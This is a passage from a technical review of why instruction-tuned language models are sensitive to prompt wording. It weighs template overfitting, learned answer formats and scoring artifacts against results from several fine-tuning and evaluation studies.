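A definition without label information helped no more than having no definition, as the answer-format view predicts. Yin and colleagues also concluded that models hardly need descriptions of the input. Their 770-million-parameter T5 fits that conclusion, since its score rose from 60.2 to 64.7 without those descriptions, but the larger model's score fell by about six points. Larger models seem to use more of the information in a definition.

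The results for labels also show that models use more than the answer format. When a task's labels had already occurred in training, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing the explanations of the labels lowered performance by 13.2 points. When the labels were new, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points and removing the explanations lowered it by 6.1. A model that has often answered "yes" or "no" can produce these words without a list, but it still needs an explanation of what "yes" stands for in the task at hand, which is part of the instruction's meaning.

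Yin and colleagues then shortened the definitions automatically, deleting a phrase whenever its removal did not lower the model's score. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, this removed 59% of the text and raised the score on fresh examples from 50.3 to 53.1. The procedure kept 80% of the label explanations but only about a third of the input descriptions. This does not show that the model had ignored the deleted text, because the procedure used 100 labelled examples per task to choose its deletions and may have removed phrases that were misleading the model.

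### Changing the answer words

If models mainly learn answer formats, unusual answer words should hurt performance more than unusual instructions. Webson and Pavlick tested both in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, again using inference examples. Some of their templates put an irrelevant sentence between the premise and the hypothesis, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long. Models trained on a few examples learned as fast with these templates as with proper instructions.

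The answer words had a much larger effect. With ALBERT, a small model trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points. T0 learned faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph started with "the" and used "yes" and "no" as answers than from one that asked a proper question but used "cat" and "dog". Even "agree" and "disagree" were harder to learn than "yes" and "no".

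With no training examples, T0++ reached 78% accuracy when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with a proper inference question. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had judged the grammar, it would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any kind of irrelevant or misleading template. This shows that it was sensitive to the instruction's meaning, even though some meaningless prompts worked just as well.

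In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) varied the answer words to test whether models can go against their habits. A verbalizer is the rule that assigns an output word to each label. Their prompts stated this rule explicitly, for example telling the model to output "negative" if a film review is positive. On nine two-label datasets, they compared natural answer words with neutral ones, such as "lake" and "river", and with reversed ones.

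The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral words, such as "lake", as with natural ones. This is a problem for a strict version of the answer-format view, since "lake" is not a familiar way to describe a film review. Smaller models did worse with neutral words.

When the original label names were reversed, ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored close to 50% on average, but their results varied widely by dataset. On one set of film reviews, ChatGPT gained a point and GPT-4 lost five. On SICK, an inference dataset, ChatGPT lost 96 points and GPT-4 lost 99. A model that guessed would still be right about half the time, so a loss of 99 points means that GPT-4 gave the wrong word almost every time. It evidently recognised how the two sentences were related but used the usual word for that relation, despite the instruction. Asking the models to reason step by step helped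 on the inference datasets, but overall GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower with reversed names than with natural ones.

Small models can also fail to adopt reversed labels from examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models that saw examples with reversed labels gave the reversed label for 51.6% of the film reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another, about the same as guessing between two labels.

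### How a format takes over during fine-tuning

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, tracked how a model learns an answer format during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model, on an inference dataset whose only answers are "True" and "False". During training, they also tested it on trivia questions, each preceded by one worked example. After 300 training steps, 90% of its responses to these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its responses to requests for a German translation were also "True" or "False". They call this format specialization.

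Wang and colleagues also showed that the model learns the format before the task. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. They computed this direction for the real dataset and for a copy with randomly shuffled labels. A model can learn from the shuffled copy that the answer is "True" or "False", but not which one is right. At the start of training, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. This fits Kung and Peng's finding that one example per task was enough to make nearly all answers valid.

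ProMoT, a proposed remedy for overfitting to format, trains the model in two stages. The first leaves the model unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed in front of the input. These vectors absorb most of the format. The second freezes the vectors and trains the model with them in place. Users then remove the vectors for tasks with a different format.

| mT5 | Inference accuracy | Trivia, exact match | News summaries, Rouge-2 |
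|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.7 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| After ProMoT | 92.8 | 17.6 | 7.0 |

The two methods taught the inference task equally well, so learning it did not require losing the other abilities. Even with ProMoT, however, the model's German translation score, already low at 4.0, fell to 2.0.

Fine-tuning on one dataset is an extreme case, since instruction tuning mixes many answer formats. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding one more task, translation from English into French, kept the trivia score at 15.8. But the score for translation into German fell to 0.9, perhaps because the model had learned that translations come out in French. With ProMoT, training on the same two tasks raised the German score to 18.8. Mixing tasks thus kept the model from using one format for everything, but it could still learn to use one format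 for all tasks of a similar kind.

### Tests on newer models

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tested whether training instructions need to make sense. They tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples. They deleted, replaced, inserted, shuffled or misspelled words in some or all of the instructions, but left the inputs and answers intact. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6% on MMLU after training only on damaged instructions and 78.1% after training on clean ones.

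In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on instructions with every word shuffled. The model scored 62.3% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 60.9% after training on the original instructions. Tuning lowered the score in both cases, from 65.8%, so these tasks provide little evidence about what makes tuning work. The test prompts also contained worked examples. The models still depended on some words at test time. The large Llama, trained on damaged instructions, failed a question about adjective order when "following" replaced "correct" in the instruction.

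Learned answer formats can also be hard to override. For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,012 questions that go against the conventions of tuning data. One is a request for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs or a list. On the English questions about unconventional formatting, GPT-5 scored 72.7%, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 21.7%. The version of that Qwen3 model that reasons before answering scored 57.9%. The version without reasoning scored 85.4% when asked for code without comments, so some conventions are easier to override than others. There were only 41 English formatting questions. The link to tuning is an inference, because the tuning data of most of these models is not public.

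*ListQA* (2026) provides evidence against the view that tuning teaches mostly format. On questions that call for lists of facts, instruction tuning substantially improved the content of all three tested models' answers but barely improved their compliance with the list format. The format comparison favours the untuned models, because they saw worked examples and the tuned models did not. Even so, examples alone were enough to teach the format.

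### Changing only the format or only the wording

Under both the template-overfitting view and the answer-format view, tuning does not teach a model to act on the full meaning of an instruction. The template-overfitting view predicts that performance will drop when the wording changes and the answer format stays the same. The answer-format view predicts little drop in that case, but a large one when the format changes and the wording stays the same.

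Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied only the answer format in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models and Mistral-7B on six tasks, using one task and one format at a time, then tested each tuned model in all four formats: a plain answer, a raw text span, a JSON field and an answer inside a tag. Across four sets of runs, 70 combinations of task and format gained at least ten points in the format used for training. In 20 of these, less than a fifth of the gain carried over to the other formats. On one inference task, training with raw spans raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that format and by almost nothing in the others.

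Gan and colleagues conclude that a model stores a skill together with its format. Another explanation is possible, because they measured each gain against the untuned model's score in the same format, and those scores differed widely between formats, by up to 70 points on one set of science questions. If the untuned model could do a task in three formats and failed only in the fourth, training in the fourth would produce a large gain there and leave little to gain in the others. The model would then have learned a format and no new skill, as the answer-format view claims. In the other 50 combinations, at least a fifth of the gain carried over, so the dependence on format is common but far from universal.

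Choi found that scores varied widely across instructions with the same two labels. This counts against the view that models learn only the answer format. Whether or not familiarity is the reason, wording can matter a great deal even when the permitted answers stay the same.

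## The view that scoring methods create much of the sensitivity

A third view is that much of the reported sensitivity may be measurement error and have little to do with the wordings in the tuning set. A model may make the same decision under every wording, while the rule that turns its output into a score marks that decision wrong under some of them. This challenges the assumption, shared by the template-overfitting and answer-format views, that a lower score means a worse answer.

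### How a steady answer can get an unsteady score

Suppose a model chooses the correct option, B, for a multiple-choice question however the prompt is worded. It might write "B" after one instruction, "Option 2" after another, and the full text of the option after a third. A scoring rule that accepts only a single letter would mark only the first of these answers correct.

Forced choice avoids this problem because the model writes nothing, but it can go wrong in another way. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two versions. In cloze scoring, the researcher attaches each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities of the option texts, so the options never appear together. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the researcher takes the most probable letter after "Answer:".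 This makes sense if the model would write a letter there. If the instruction asks for a sentence such as "The answer is B", the most likely next word is "The", and the researcher is comparing letters that the model was unlikely to write.

Two studies of multiple-choice questions found signs of this problem. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the text that instruction-tuned models wrote. The first token often didn't match the written answer and was more sensitive to the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the questions were altered. For Mistral, the only model whose first token usually matched its text, the two methods were about equally stable.

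### The same answers scored twice

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, made the general case that scoring exaggerates sensitivity. They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each benchmark that GPT-4o produced by paraphrasing the original prompts. For multiple-choice questions, the templates also differ in how they label the options and request the answer. One asks for "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, while another ends with "Response:".

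Hua and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first used conventional rules: forced choice for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, word overlap for NarrativeQA (questions about stories), and an extraction program for MATH (mathematics problems). The second used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer. SimpleQA (factual questions) had no conventional rule, so only the judge scored it.

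The difference was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Under forced choice, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored its written answers, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Most of these questions have four options, so with at least one template the model did no better than guessing under forced choice, although about 90% of its written answers with that template were correct.

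Hua and colleagues also asked whether different templates rank the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the order never changes. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same models. The first four rows cover four models, and the MATH row covers all seven.

| Benchmark | Conventional rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
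| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The extraction program for MATH recognises equivalent expressions, and it gave nearly the same result as the judge. A fixed rule can therefore work well if it accepts different ways of writing a correct answer. By contrast, NarrativeQA's rule gave "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years".

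The effect also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023. Scoring its answers with the judge lowered the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

Sun and colleagues also used forced choice when they compared seen and unseen instructions, so part of the drop they measured could be the kind of error that Hua and colleagues found.

### What better scoring leaves unexplained

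To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has minimal impact, but the model got the other 27% right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%.

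This criterion is strict, since one different answer out of twelve breaks the agreement. The MATH templates also came with different worked examples, so wording was not the only thing that changed there. Even so, Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge barely moved across templates, while its answers to 7 of the 50 questions in the human check switched between right and wrong. Better scoring steadied the average but not every answer, and local variance reveals this same weakness of dataset averages.

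The judge can also add variation. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge left most results almost unchanged. But for answers written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 2.0 points with Gemini as judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

Other studies have found judges sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to choose the better of two responses, using two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between judgements from very similar prompts ranged from 0.0 to 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But choosing the better response leaves more room for disagreement than checking an answer against a key, and Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the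 students on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed more among themselves.

Mathematics offers another test, because two different final numbers cannot be the same answer written differently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measured nine models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, with original and paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 6.4 points, and the models sometimes gave different numbers even when the right-or-wrong mark stayed the same. A lenient judge would not remove these differences. However, strong and weak models lost similar amounts, as would also happen if a few of the paraphrases had changed the problem.

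### Two scoring rules on one tuned model

Choi tested whether the scoring rule can change the conclusion about tuning. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads a search query and an Amazon product and answers "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Choi tuned it on 20,000 query-product pairs using a single instruction, either the first or the tenth of a set of ten, with three runs per instruction, and then tested the tuned models with all ten instructions under both scoring rules.

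| | Before tuning | Tuned on instruction 1 | Tuned on instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, free generation | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Mean accuracy, forced choice | 65.5% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Sensitivity, free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Sensitivity, forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Tuning appears to have made the model more sensitive to wording under free generation, but not under forced choice. Badly formatted answers cannot explain this difference, because 99.8% of the outputs were valid labels. The two methods can disagree when the decision is close. Choi concludes that the measured sensitivity depends on the whole procedure for obtaining and scoring an answer.

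The differences are small, and Choi reports no significance test for them. The accuracies before tuning are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test set of 600 pairs. At that size, a change of 0.002 in accuracy corresponds to about one pair.

The ten test instructions include the one used for training. For the model tuned on instruction 1, that instruction accounts for the whole rise in the standard deviation of the average scores under free generation. Across the other nine instructions, the standard deviation fell from 0.0125 to 0.0084. For the model tuned on instruction 10, the standard deviation still rose with the training instruction excluded, from 0.0124 to 0.0149.

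Choi's scores also allow a more direct test of template overfitting, because each of the two training instructions is familiar to one tuned model and new to the other:

| Test instruction and scoring rule | Tuned on this instruction | Tuned on the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1, free generation | 70.3% | 68.8% |
| Instruction 10, free generation | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Instruction 1, forced choice | 69.6% | 68.6% |
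| Instruction 10, forced choice | 69.7% | 68.6% |

The familiar wording has an advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 points under free generation and about one point under forced choice. Any general advantage of a better-written instruction cancels out because both models answer the same prompt. One point is only about six pairs out of 600, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that familiarity still has an effect when the scoring rule changes.

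### Whether forced choice hides real failures

Hua and colleagues found that forced choice exaggerates sensitivity. Sadrieh argues that it conceals sensitivity, because the model only has to rank the possible answers it is given. The correct option needs to be only slightly more probable than the others, even though the model's own text could begin differently, take another form or ignore the instruction. A deployed model has to write its answer without a list of options, so a steady forced-choice score does not guarantee steady behaviour for users.

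Sadrieh compared the two rules by tuning four models with ten training methods and testing them on eleven held-out datasets. The table gives the gap between the best and worst templates for models tuned on several templates in random order. Free generation uses Rouge-L and forced choice uses accuracy, both from 0 to 1.

| Model | Gap, free generation | Gap, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.31 | 0.16 |
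| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Forced choice also made the training methods look more alike. On the larger Qwen3 model, their average scores ranged from 0.501 to 0.599 under free generation but only from 0.494 to 0.498 under forced choice. The larger Llama model was an exception, as the gap between the highest and lowest averages grew from 0.027 under free generation to 0.056 under forced choice.

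Sadrieh attributes the narrow ranges to a ceiling effect, in which capable models already do so well that there is little room for differences. But the ceiling here is an accuracy of about 0.50, and guessing would score about 0.42 on these datasets, most of which have two or three possible answers. Scores can also be close together because the models do little better than guessing, as GPT-3's were on most of its inference prompts.

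Individual answers did not necessarily become steadier as the gaps narrowed. For three of the four models in the table, local variance on solvable examples was higher under forced choice than under Rouge-L. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Rouge-L gives partial credit and forced choice does not, but they do not support the idea that the models were making the same decision all along.

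Sadrieh's clearest evidence against a purely scoring-based account comes from reading the outputs. He selected the six COPA examples on which the smaller Llama model's answers varied most across seven templates. The model always wrote one of the two options offered, so the variation in its choices did not come from answer format. Given that a couple got engaged, it answered under three templates that they planned a wedding and under the other four that they took some time apart. Because he selected extreme cases, they don't show how common such changes are, but they do show that wording can change the decision itself.

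The findings of Hua and colleagues and Sadrieh are compatible because the two studies compared forced choice with different scoring methods. Hua and colleagues used a lenient judge, and their templates often asked for something other than a bare letter. Sadrieh used Rouge-L, which can penalise a correct answer for being worded differently from the reference. Having a judge mark Sadrieh's outputs would separate the wrong answers from correct ones that were worded differently.

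### When a badly formatted answer is a real failure

Nathawani reports in *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* that NVIDIA tested early versions of its Nemotron models on internal science and mathematics benchmarks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 points with the phrasing of the question. In one example, a model scored 82% with "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?". According to Nathawani, such models can solve the problem, but small changes in wording cause them to format the answer incorrectly, so the scoring program rejects it.

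Nathawani does not report how many answers failed for this reason, so it is unclear how much of the eight-point difference comes from formatting. He also blames training data that used a single prompt style, and NVIDIA has since varied the style. On his account, template overfitting can cause scoring errors, because a model that has tied its answer format to one wording may give the right answer in the wrong form when the wording changes. Scoring the answers with a judge would then remove the drop, even though overfitting had caused it.

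Flaws in the test cause some formatting failures. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a cybersecurity benchmark whose prompt contained a literal placeholder where the answer should go. Four of ten models mishandled the placeholder, for example by copying it or returning almost nothing, and all four gave valid answers once it was removed. On another benchmark, the scoring program took the first option letter in one model's explanation as its answer, which left a gap of 48 points between that model and its peers.

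In other cases, a better scoring rule would not help because the output contains no answer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes models that were told to put the answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Some copied the word "ANSWER" from the instruction into the box instead of solving the problem. A user who had written that instruction would have received nothing useful, though the instruction was arguably badly designed.

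The harm done by a correct answer in the wrong form depends on the instruction and on how the result is used. A person can easily read "Option 2" instead of "B", but a program that expects a letter in a box may stop working. If the instruction specified the format, the model failed to follow part of it. Otherwise, a strict scoring rule penalises the model for breaking a requirement that the instruction didn't include.

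The judge that Hua and colleagues used scored only the final answer, even when the template asked for a particular phrase. It therefore measures whether the model knows the answer, which their results show is much steadier across templates than earlier scores suggested. It does not measure how reliably the model follows formatting instructions. A developer who needs machine-readable output would have to report correctness and format compliance separately.

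### What each view predicts

The three views can all be partly true, but their strict versions imply different results. The scoring view is the easiest to test, because researchers can save a model's outputs and score them again with a different rule. Comparing models of different sizes is the least useful way to distinguish the views, because larger models may follow instructions better in general, which would reduce sensitivity whatever its cause.

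| Question | Template overfitting | Answer format | Scoring methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more templates per dataset help? | Yes, on unseen wordings, even if every template expects the same answer format | Only if the added templates bring new answer formats | They raise scores under strict rules by making answers more uniform, but hardly change judged scores |
| Does tuning on one instruction narrow a model? | Yes, the training wording gains an advantage over equivalent ones under any sound scoring rule | It ties the model to one answer format, but new wordings with that format work about as well | Any apparent narrowing depends on the rule and mostly disappears when a judge marks the answers |
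| Does training on paraphrases help? | Yes, including on paraphrases the model has not seen | Little, unless the answer format varies too | It reduces formatting errors but changes few decisions |
| Does scale remove the effect? | Not by itself, since a large model can also learn the training wordings | Largely, once a model can produce whatever format the prompt requests | Sensitivity falls under strict rules as formatting improves, and is small at every size under a judge |

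## Whether more templates per dataset make models steadier

If models learn the wordings in their tuning set, giving each dataset more wordings should help them handle new ones. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset for this reason, but found that the extra templates had almost no effect. Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test on T0 in the same year and did find a benefit.

### Two early experiments

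Wei and colleagues tuned models on seven clusters of tasks and tested them on three others: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and answering questions from memory. They used one, four or ten templates per dataset, and one or four datasets per cluster. Going from one dataset to four raised average performance by almost 10%. Adding templates made very little difference with one dataset per cluster, and none with four.

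The total number of wordings therefore mattered less than the variety of data. Seven datasets with four templates each contain 28 wordings. Four datasets per cluster with one template each contain no more than that, but they did clearly better. Still, tuning on a wide range of tasks does not make a model insensitive to wording. Gu and colleagues found that a T5 model tuned on more than 1,000 tasks was still fragile when instructions were in an unfamiliar format. They noted that most tuning sets give only one instruction per example.

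Wei and colleagues called the small effect of templates striking, since they had written ten per dataset to prevent overfitting. They suggested that models as large as theirs may not easily overfit to a single task. If so, the extra templates would have had little overfitting to prevent.

Sanh and colleagues kept the datasets fixed and varied the average number of prompts per dataset. They tested every version on the same 11 held-out datasets and measured spread by the interquartile range.

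| Change in prompts per dataset | Median accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Often much higher | No consistent change |
| 1 to 5.7 | Higher on 8 of 11 datasets | Narrower on 7 of 11 |
| 5.7 to 8.03 | Higher on 9 of 11 | Narrower on 8 of 11 |

All the tuned versions trained for the same number of steps, so the ones with more prompts did not benefit from longer training.

Sanh and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the counts are only modest evidence of a narrower spread. If the extra prompts had no effect and each dataset were equally likely to go either way, the spread would narrow on seven or more of the 11 datasets about 27% of the time, while the median would rise on nine or more about 3% of the time. Three of the 11 datasets are rounds of the same inference dataset, ANLI, so they are not fully independent.

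The last step also added prompts that turn a dataset's task into a different one, such as writing a question to fit a given answer. The step from 1 to 5.7 prompts per dataset is a better test of wording because all of its prompts keep the original task.

### Why the results differ

Sanh and colleagues hypothesize that their prompts were more varied than FLAN's in length and creativity. Ten short, very similar templates may teach a model little more than one does. Wei and colleagues listed FLAN's short instructions as a limitation. Sanh and colleagues did not test their hypothesis. A direct test would tune the same model on each set of templates separately, keeping the datasets and the number of templates the same.

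FLAN listed the permitted answers in every classification prompt, while T0's prompts varied in whether they listed them and in which words they accepted. An extra T0 prompt could therefore introduce a new answer format as well as a new wording, while an extra FLAN template mostly added wording. The answer-format view would also predict a larger benefit for T0.

Architecture is a less convincing explanation. T0 has separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, and its pretraining included filling gaps in text, while FLAN is a single network pretrained to predict the next token. Sanh and colleagues mentioned this difference to explain why instruction tuning improved T0 on held-out tasks even at 3 billion parameters but made FLAN's 8-billion-parameter version worse. Those results concern whether tuning helps at all, not how many templates it needs.

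Model size could matter more. FLAN is more than ten times the size of T0, and Wei and colleagues' explanation depends on large models being harder to overfit. But neither group compared different numbers of templates at different model sizes.

The two groups also measured different things. Wei and colleagues' template experiment reports average performance, which can stay the same while the scores for different wordings move closer together. In their main results, which used all ten templates for tuning, there was still plenty of variation to reduce. The standard deviation of FLAN's accuracy across test templates was 7.9 points on RTE and 14.7 points on CB, both inference datasets, though CB has only 56 test examples. On HellaSwag it was 0.5 points. The template experiment is therefore evidence that more templates did not raise the average, but it does not show whether they made the model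 steadier.

### When varied prompts lower performance

In *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) found that varied prompts can lower scores. They trained T5 models on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark. One version marked each task with a fixed code that didn't describe the task. Another used four to seven PromptSource templates per task, choosing one at random for each example. The average score was 75.6 with the codes and 73.7 with the varied templates. The varied templates did worse on all nine test sets (one task has two), by 0.05 to 5.3 points.

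Mueller and colleagues describe this as an increase in negative transfer, which occurs when training on several tasks together makes a model worse at one of them than training on that task alone. They report an average of 77.55 for models trained on single tasks, higher than either joint version. But the nine scores they list for those models average 74.5. Compared with 74.5, joint training improved performance by about one point with codes and lowered it by about one point with varied templates. The difference between codes and templates is the same whichever single-task average is used.

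They suggest that with so few tasks, several wordings per task may only confuse the model about which task it is doing. Shared answer words could also contribute. In a separate experiment, their models tended to do worse when different tasks used the same labels, and PromptSource templates often reuse words such as "yes" and "no".

These results do not contradict the T0 experiment, because Mueller and colleagues tested only tasks from the training set. A fixed code works well for marking a task the model already knows but cannot describe a new one. They also did not test new wordings, so the lower average does not show that the model trained on varied templates was less steady.

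### From one template to all of them

Sadrieh ran a finer comparison on two small models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. He tuned them on the first one, two or three templates of each dataset, then on the largest group of templates that expect the same answers (5.3 on average), and finally on all the templates that passed his manual check (6.3 on average). He shuffled the examples in the multi-template settings. The table gives Rouge-L scores on the held-out tasks, the same 11 datasets that Sanh and colleagues used. Local variance covers only examples that the model solved under at least one template.

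| Templates per dataset | Llama: mean | Llama: worst template | Llama: local variance | Qwen: mean | Qwen: worst template | Qwen: local variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.274 | 0.149 | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.127 | 0.532 | 0.379 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.269 | 0.120 | 0.538 | 0.392 | 0.125 |
| 5.3 | 0.522 | 0.309 | 0.114 | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.124 |
| 6.3 | 0.541 | 0.375 | 0.114 | 0.549 | 0.452 | 0.119 |

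The Qwen model's mean rose at every step, but by less per template as more were added. The second template added 0.011, the third added 0.006, and the next two or so added 0.009 together. The Llama model gained 0.046 from the second template and lost most of that with the third.

Sadrieh suggests that the third template was a poor one for this model. The model averaged 0.472 when trained on the third template alone, compared with 0.493 when trained on the second alone. That may explain part of the dip, but chance differences between training runs could also contribute. His significance tests resample the test examples, so they do not measure how much the scores would change if he repeated the training.

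The extra templates mostly helped with the wordings the models handled worst. With all the templates instead of one, Qwen's best-template score barely changed, from 0.634 to 0.636, while its worst-template score rose from 0.379 to 0.452. Llama's best-template score fell slightly, from 0.635 to 0.630, and its worst rose from 0.274 to 0.375. The gap between best and worst narrowed for both models but was still 0.18 for Qwen and 0.26 for Llama.

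The step from 5.3 to 6.3 templates is hard to interpret because it added templates with different answer formats and apparently more data too. Sadrieh excluded datasets with fewer than three same-answer templates from the 5.3 setting, and the averages he reports match 38 datasets for that setting and all 48 for the 6.3 setting. Llama's worst-template score rose by 0.066 at this step, its largest rise in the comparison, but the ten additional datasets or the new answer formats could be responsible.

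The amount of training also increased with the number of templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik define the multi-template tuning set as every example written out under every template, and in Sadrieh's comparison each model went through its tuning set once. A model with 5.3 templates per dataset therefore took about five times as many training steps as a model with one. Sadrieh did not equalise the steps, partly because longer training had not improved results in early tests. In the T0 experiment, however, the median rose even though the number of steps stayed the same.

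### Trained tasks and held-out tasks

Sadrieh also tested the models on new examples from the training datasets, using the same-answer templates. Extra templates helped much more on these examples than on held-out tasks.

| Change from 1 to 5.3 templates | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: mean | +0.124 | +0.041 |
| Llama: local variance | −58% | −23% |
| Qwen: mean | +0.076 | +0.027 |
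| Qwen: local variance | −52% | −7% |

Sadrieh attributes the difference largely to coverage. On trained tasks, the multi-template model had been trained on every wording in the test, while the single-template model had been trained on only one of about five. On held-out tasks, all the wordings were new to both models, so the multi-template model lost this advantage. Any general ability to handle new wordings that it had gained from the variety gave it a much smaller advantage.

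Coverage is not the whole explanation, however. The single-template Llama model scored 0.653 with the best template for each trained dataset. If its training template was among those tested, as the setup implies, it scored at most 0.653 on that template. The multi-template model averaged 0.705 across all the templates, so it did better on a typical wording than the single-template model did on the one it was trained on. The same holds for Qwen, where the corresponding scores were 0.691 and 0.698. The additional training steps could explain this advantage.

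Gains on trained tasks also shrank as templates were added. Llama's mean score rose from 0.581 with one template to 0.661 with two, 0.678 with three and 0.705 with an average of 5.3. It then slipped to 0.699 with an average of 6.3, although Sadrieh describes the curve as rising throughout. The test did not include the last templates added, so training on them could do little to raise the score.

*A Multi-Modal AI Copilot for Single-Cell Analysis with Instruction Following* (2025) tests new wordings of trained tasks, which neither of Sadrieh's tests does. The effect of wording is easiest to separate from the difficulty of a new task in this case. The researchers trained InstructCell, a model that answers instructions about measurements from individual cells, on 0.5%, 5%, 50% or 100% of their templates. They then used unseen templates to test how well it identified cell types and predicted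 sensitivity to drugs.

Training InstructCell on more templates made its performance vary less across the unseen wordings. Using all the templates instead of half left accuracy about the same but lowered the standard deviation. A study that measured only average accuracy, as the FLAN experiment did, would have missed this benefit. The result comes from one specialised model, and the researchers left out a third task, generating cell data, because the model sometimes produced no cells when trained on 5% of the templates or fewer.

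### The number of templates and the choice of template

A larger set of templates might help because of its size, or because it is more likely to include a few especially good templates. To separate these explanations, Sadrieh trained models on a single template per dataset and varied how he chose it. One version used the templates that had scored highest on the training tasks with a model already tuned on several templates, and another used those that had scored lowest.

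| Training template for each dataset | Llama: mean on held-out tasks | Qwen: mean on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.481 | 0.521 |
| Second | 0.493 | 0.514 |
| Third | 0.472 | 0.516 |
| Random | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.449 | 0.532 |
| Lowest-scoring | 0.421 | 0.541 |
| Several (5.3 on average) | 0.522 | 0.548 |

None of the single-template models matched the average score of the multi-template model. Training on the highest-scoring templates did not reliably help. On Llama, they did worse than random templates, and on Qwen, they did worse than the lowest-scoring ones. A template that works well with a tuned model is not necessarily a good one to train on. Training on an awkward template might even help more, although on Llama the lowest-scoring templates gave the worst result.

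The two models had the same highest-scoring template on only about 30% of datasets, and the same lowest-scoring template on about 43%. Chance alone would produce a match on roughly one dataset in six, so some templates seem to be better or worse for both models. But the overlap is too small for a developer to choose a template with one model and rely on it for another.

The advantage of several templates is less clear for local variance. Llama trained on the third template alone had a local variance of 0.103, lower than the 0.114 it reached with all templates. Qwen trained on the lowest-scoring templates had a local variance of 0.120, between its results with 5.3 and 6.3 templates. Training on a single template can therefore make a model's answers to individual examples about as steady as training on several does, but with a lower average score. It is hard to know in advance which template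 will do this.

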